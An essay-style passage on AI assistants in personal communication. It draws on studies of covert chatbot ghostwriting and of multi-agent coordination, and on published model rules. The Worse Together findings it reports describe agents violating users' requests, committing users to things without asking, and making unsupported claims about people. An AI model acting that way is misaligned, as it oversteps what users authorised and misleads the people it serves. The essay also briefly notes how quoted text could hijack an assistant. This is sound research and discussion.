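Many users rehearsed messages with a chatbot before sending them. One kept checking whether a text came across as too cold or too harsh. Others asked what a partner had probably meant. One writer uploaded the entire chat history of her relationship and got the answer that her boyfriend was the better communicator. Wang and Luppi think consent matters most here, since the partner's words go to a third party the partner didn't choose. They cite an interviewee in an earlier study who balked at pasting in a partner's messages because "it's also their texts".

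Users often defended the practice by saying that the feelings were theirs and only the wording came from AI. Wang and Luppi call finding that wording "articulation labor" and argue that people can hand it over while still doing the feeling themselves. Some of their examples blur this distinction. One user couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until they typed it out to ChatGPT and it asked them a question. If the assistant helps Ana decide what she feels, it shapes the content of her message to Ben as well as the wording.

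Partners who found out mostly reacted badly. One woman posted that she had learned her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. The top commenter objected more to the lying than to the AI. Another woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but it led to some difficult conversations, and she took it as a sign that he cared.

These accounts can't show how common covert triads are, and Wang and Luppi don't claim that they do. They chose varied cases to develop concepts. Search phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me" also tend to turn up posts about trouble and discovery, so the collection probably over-represents hidden and disputed use. Partners who never find out can't post about it, and those who don't mind have little reason to.

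The accounts are also about romance. Simmel thought intimacy depends on what two people show only to each other, but siblings rarely expect that exclusivity. Ben probably assumes that Ana discusses him with her friends, so a hidden adviser would surprise him less than it would surprise a husband, though he might mind a hidden author just as much as a husband would.

### When Ana should tell him

Someone who uses an assistant to write a message should say so when the recipient would otherwise rely on something that the assistant's help has made untrue. A duty to disclose every use would be unreasonable, since nobody discloses using a spellchecker. When Ana texts Ben the time of a doctor's appointment, he relies only on the time. But when she apologises, he takes her words as a sign that she has thought about what hurt him. She has misled him if the assistant worked that out and she only pressed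 send, but not if she worked it out herself and the assistant improved the phrasing.

Ana needn't tell Ben that the assistant helped with one difficult text, just as she wouldn't tell him if Carla had helped. But the assistant has written nearly all of Ana's messages since the summer, which Carla could hardly have done. Ben is mostly wrong to believe that he has been hearing from his sister every week.

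Ana could tell him once that she has been using an assistant to write to him because she loses her temper otherwise. The experiments on disclosure suggest he might think less of her for it, but he could then read her messages with that in mind, or ask her to ring instead. If he asks whether she uses AI, she should tell him the truth.

This duty is Ana's, so the assistant can remind her of it but shouldn't tell Ben behind her back. A provider could label every assisted message automatically, but with a crude label, recipients couldn't tell a corrected comma from a ghostwritten apology. The label would also expose people who use AI because of dyslexia or another disability they prefer to keep private.

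The question does not arise when both people use the assistant openly. One couple in Wang and Luppi's collection kept having the same argument about chores, so they turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to "translate" each side to the other. The woman found it helpful because neither of them had to be the bad guy.

### An advocate that considers the other side

Ana's assistant is closer to an advocate, since it works for her alone. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) tested whether an assistant can serve one person and still take others into account. In the study, 711 people in the United States discussed divisive political topics online, in groups that began with three or four members. After each of four three-minute rounds, people could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

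Some participants wrote without help. Others saw suggestions from GPT-4o, which was told either to reinforce the user's opinion, even if it was divisive, or to acknowledge other members' points and look for common ground. The common-ground version also received the other members' opinions, but its suggestions still had to fit the user's view.

The main measure was the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which would be near 1 if people sorted themselves by opinion and near 0 if they mixed at random. With the considerate assistant, the correlation fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, a significant improvement compared with no assistance. The one-sided assistant made no significant difference to this measure, although it widened the gap in opinion between groups. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated opinion, so the considerate assistant seems to have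 kept people talking across disagreements without resolving them.

In a supplementary experiment, Huq and colleagues replaced the suggestions with a constant on-screen reminder to acknowledge others and cooperate. Messages became slightly more positive, but groups stayed as divided as they were without help. This comparison is weaker, because the reminder sessions took place months later and weren't part of the original random assignment.

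The experiment suggests that Ana's assistant could stay on her side and still write with Ben in mind. But the considerate assistant learned people's opinions from a survey they filled in themselves, whereas Ana's assistant knows Ben's mostly through her. Ben also can't switch families the way participants could switch groups after three minutes. If he dislikes how Ana writes, he is more likely to reply less often or stop visiting. Huq and colleagues say the results may differ in families, and warn that more contact isn't always good, for instance when it exposes someone to harassment.

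### A neutral go-between

A go-between would work for both siblings. *In the Middle, Not on Top* (Gong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CLEAR, a messaging system for clinics where doctors may see 40 to 80 patients a day, for five to seven minutes each. CLEAR puts medical instructions into plain language, helps patients draft questions, and summarises patients' concerns for providers, who still make the medical decisions.

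An early study with 6 providers and 20 patients informed the design, and a later one involved 8 providers and 20 patients. Patients said they felt safer asking the system questions that might seem too basic for a doctor, and more confident that they understood their care. Providers said they needed less preparation. But the system's consistent tone could make provisional advice sound definite, and people could come to treat a summary as the official record even if it left something out. The evidence is self-reported and comes from small groups, and Gong and colleagues report no control group.

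Patients and doctors usually want the same thing, and the doctor is accountable for the medical advice. But Ana and Ben disagree about what should happen to their mother, and neither has the final say. If an assistant passing messages between them put Ben's "I can't drop everything" into calmer words, it would be deciding how much of his refusal should reach Ana. Explaining a hospital letter to both of them in the same words would be easier to justify. Both would have to agree to use the assistant. Gong and colleagues' advice to make the system's role explicit and preserve uncertainty in its summaries would apply to siblings too.

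### An assistant on each side

If Ben got his own assistant, each sibling would have an advocate. This could correct some of the one-sidedness, or make it worse. Wang and Luppi mention couples in which each partner consults their own model, until one tells the other "my AI says you've been a bad boyfriend".

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when every member of a group has their own agent. In one of its four settings, agents arranged a group meal or trip for 4, 8 or 16 simulated users. In each of 25 scenarios, one user had a special request, such as getting only a side dish or paying more of the lodging bill to make the trip cheaper for everyone else. Nine requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

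A single agent serving everyone honoured the request about twice as often as teams of separate agents that could message each other. Teams that couldn't communicate rarely honoured it. In the messaging teams, the agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the request, but in roughly a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived.

In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, agents changed the order or booking in a way that violated the request. In more than half of the runs with the two Claude models, agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support. Paliskara and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, one of those two models, to identify these claims and didn't check its judgements against human ones. They also couldn't show that either behaviour caused the failures.

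They then repeated runs in which the Claude teams had failed, with different safeguards.

| Change on the second attempt | Request honoured, Claude Opus 5 | Request honoured, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only one lead agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each item and confirmation from its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

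This carries over best to practical arrangements. Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants are planning the siblings' visits to their mother. Ana's assistant might confirm the 14th before reading that Ben has to work, or tell Ben's assistant, without asking Ana, that she is happy to cover. Each sibling would then think the other had broken a promise, when the cause was a software error. A rule against either assistant agreeing to anything while it has unread messages would prevent some of this.

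The study is less informative about the quarrel itself, because simulated users have no hurt feelings and their requests left room for compromise. A shared assistant would still have to choose whenever the siblings wanted incompatible things. Separate assistants don't always do worse. In a setting where agents booked urgent clinic appointments, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions.

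### Company rules on people who are not the user

Anthropic's rules treat Ana and Ben differently. Askell and colleagues distinguish principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from people whose interests it should only take into account. If Claude translates for one of two people in a conversation, the other isn't a principal. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing its interests. When a user's wishes conflict with other people's well-being, Askell and colleagues want Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others.

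Claude's honesty rules apply to its own statements. It should almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, which would include Ben if it answered his texts itself. By default, it also must not deceive people into thinking they are talking with a human. But when Claude drafts a message for Ana to send, the honesty rules don't settle whether it may help her mislead Ben. Askell and colleagues treat that as a question of how likely, severe and reversible the harm is. They generally consider harm Claude does directly worse than harm it helps someone else do.

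The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm to "users or others" among its aims. Under it, a model should follow a user's request unless the request conflicts with an instruction of higher authority. OpenAI also commits to protecting people's privacy "in their interactions with AI". That wording covers Ana more clearly than Ben, who may never interact with the assistant.

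According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, nothing in a conversation can override the guidance against isolating users in that version of the Model Spec. The rule is meant to protect Ana, the user, though Ben also benefits if it keeps the assistant from driving her away from him. Under an earlier update, models acting on someone's behalf were to stay within limits agreed with the user, but Ben's agreement wasn't required. OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since.

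Under both companies' rules, Ben can't give orders to his sister Ana's assistant. Suppose he writes "please don't put this into a chatbot" and she pastes it in anyway. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat his request as information rather than a command, and OpenAI gives instructions in quoted text no authority by default. Otherwise, anyone could take control of an assistant by emailing its user. But this leaves it mostly up to Ana to respect Ben's request.

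### A warm message that hides a fall

Suppose their mother falls again in October, bruises her wrist and spends a night in hospital. Ana expects Ben to say that the fall proves their mother needs a care home. She doesn't want him to ring, so she tells the assistant what happened and asks it for a warm message saying that Mum has had a quiet week and he should enjoy his weekend.

Ben would want to know about the fall, but that alone doesn't make hiding it wrong. He would also want to know about a surprise party, and a violent former partner would want to know Ana's new address. Askell and colleagues define deception in Claude's own statements partly by whether the person would consent to the false belief if they understood what was happening. Ben would accept a lie about a party, but probably not one about the fall. Consent can't be the whole test, though, because Ana may hide her address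 from a former partner who would never agree to it. But she isn't in danger from Ben. He relies on her for news of their mother, and the fall matters to a decision they are supposed to make together.

Ana also has reasons not to tell Ben yet. She is exhausted, and waiting a day to hear from the doctor might spare them a pointless argument. Their mother, whose health is at issue, may also have asked her not to tell him. Either reason could justify saying nothing for now, but not falsely telling Ben that the week was quiet.

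A cleverer message could contain no false statements. It might say that Mum enjoyed her crossword and is looking forward to Christmas, with each detail chosen to stop Ben from asking more. Claude's rules against deceiving its own users cover this kind of selective emphasis. Ben would be just as misled, so the assistant shouldn't offer this version as the honest alternative.

The assistant should tell Ana that it won't write the false line. It could then suggest a message that deals with her actual worry, such as "Mum fell on Tuesday but is all right. I'm too tired to argue about homes this week. Can we talk on Sunday?" The assistant shouldn't contact Ben itself. It has heard only one side, and few people would ask for help with family problems if the assistant might report them to their relatives.

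The published rules don't require the assistant to decline. Under Anthropic's, helping is more acceptable because Ana asked for the message and would send it herself, but less acceptable because Ben hasn't consented and some of the harm might be permanent if their mother fell again before he could help. OpenAI's general principles of maximising users' freedom and minimising harm also conflict here. Declining seems right because the lie would only be a convenience for Ana but would deprive Ben of his say in their mother's care. By the same reasoning, the assistant can help Ana thank Ben warmly for a scarf she'll never wear.

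If Ana doesn't mention the fall and just asks for a cheerful text saying that Mum is fine, the assistant has no reason to object, so Ben's best protection is Ana's honesty. But suppose Ana has let the assistant reply for her, and Ben asks it whether Mum has fallen again. Because the assistant is now talking to Ben itself, it can't tell him that she hasn't, though it can tell him to ask Ana. He may well guess from this that Mum has fallen, which is a risk Ana takes when she lets the assistant speak for her.
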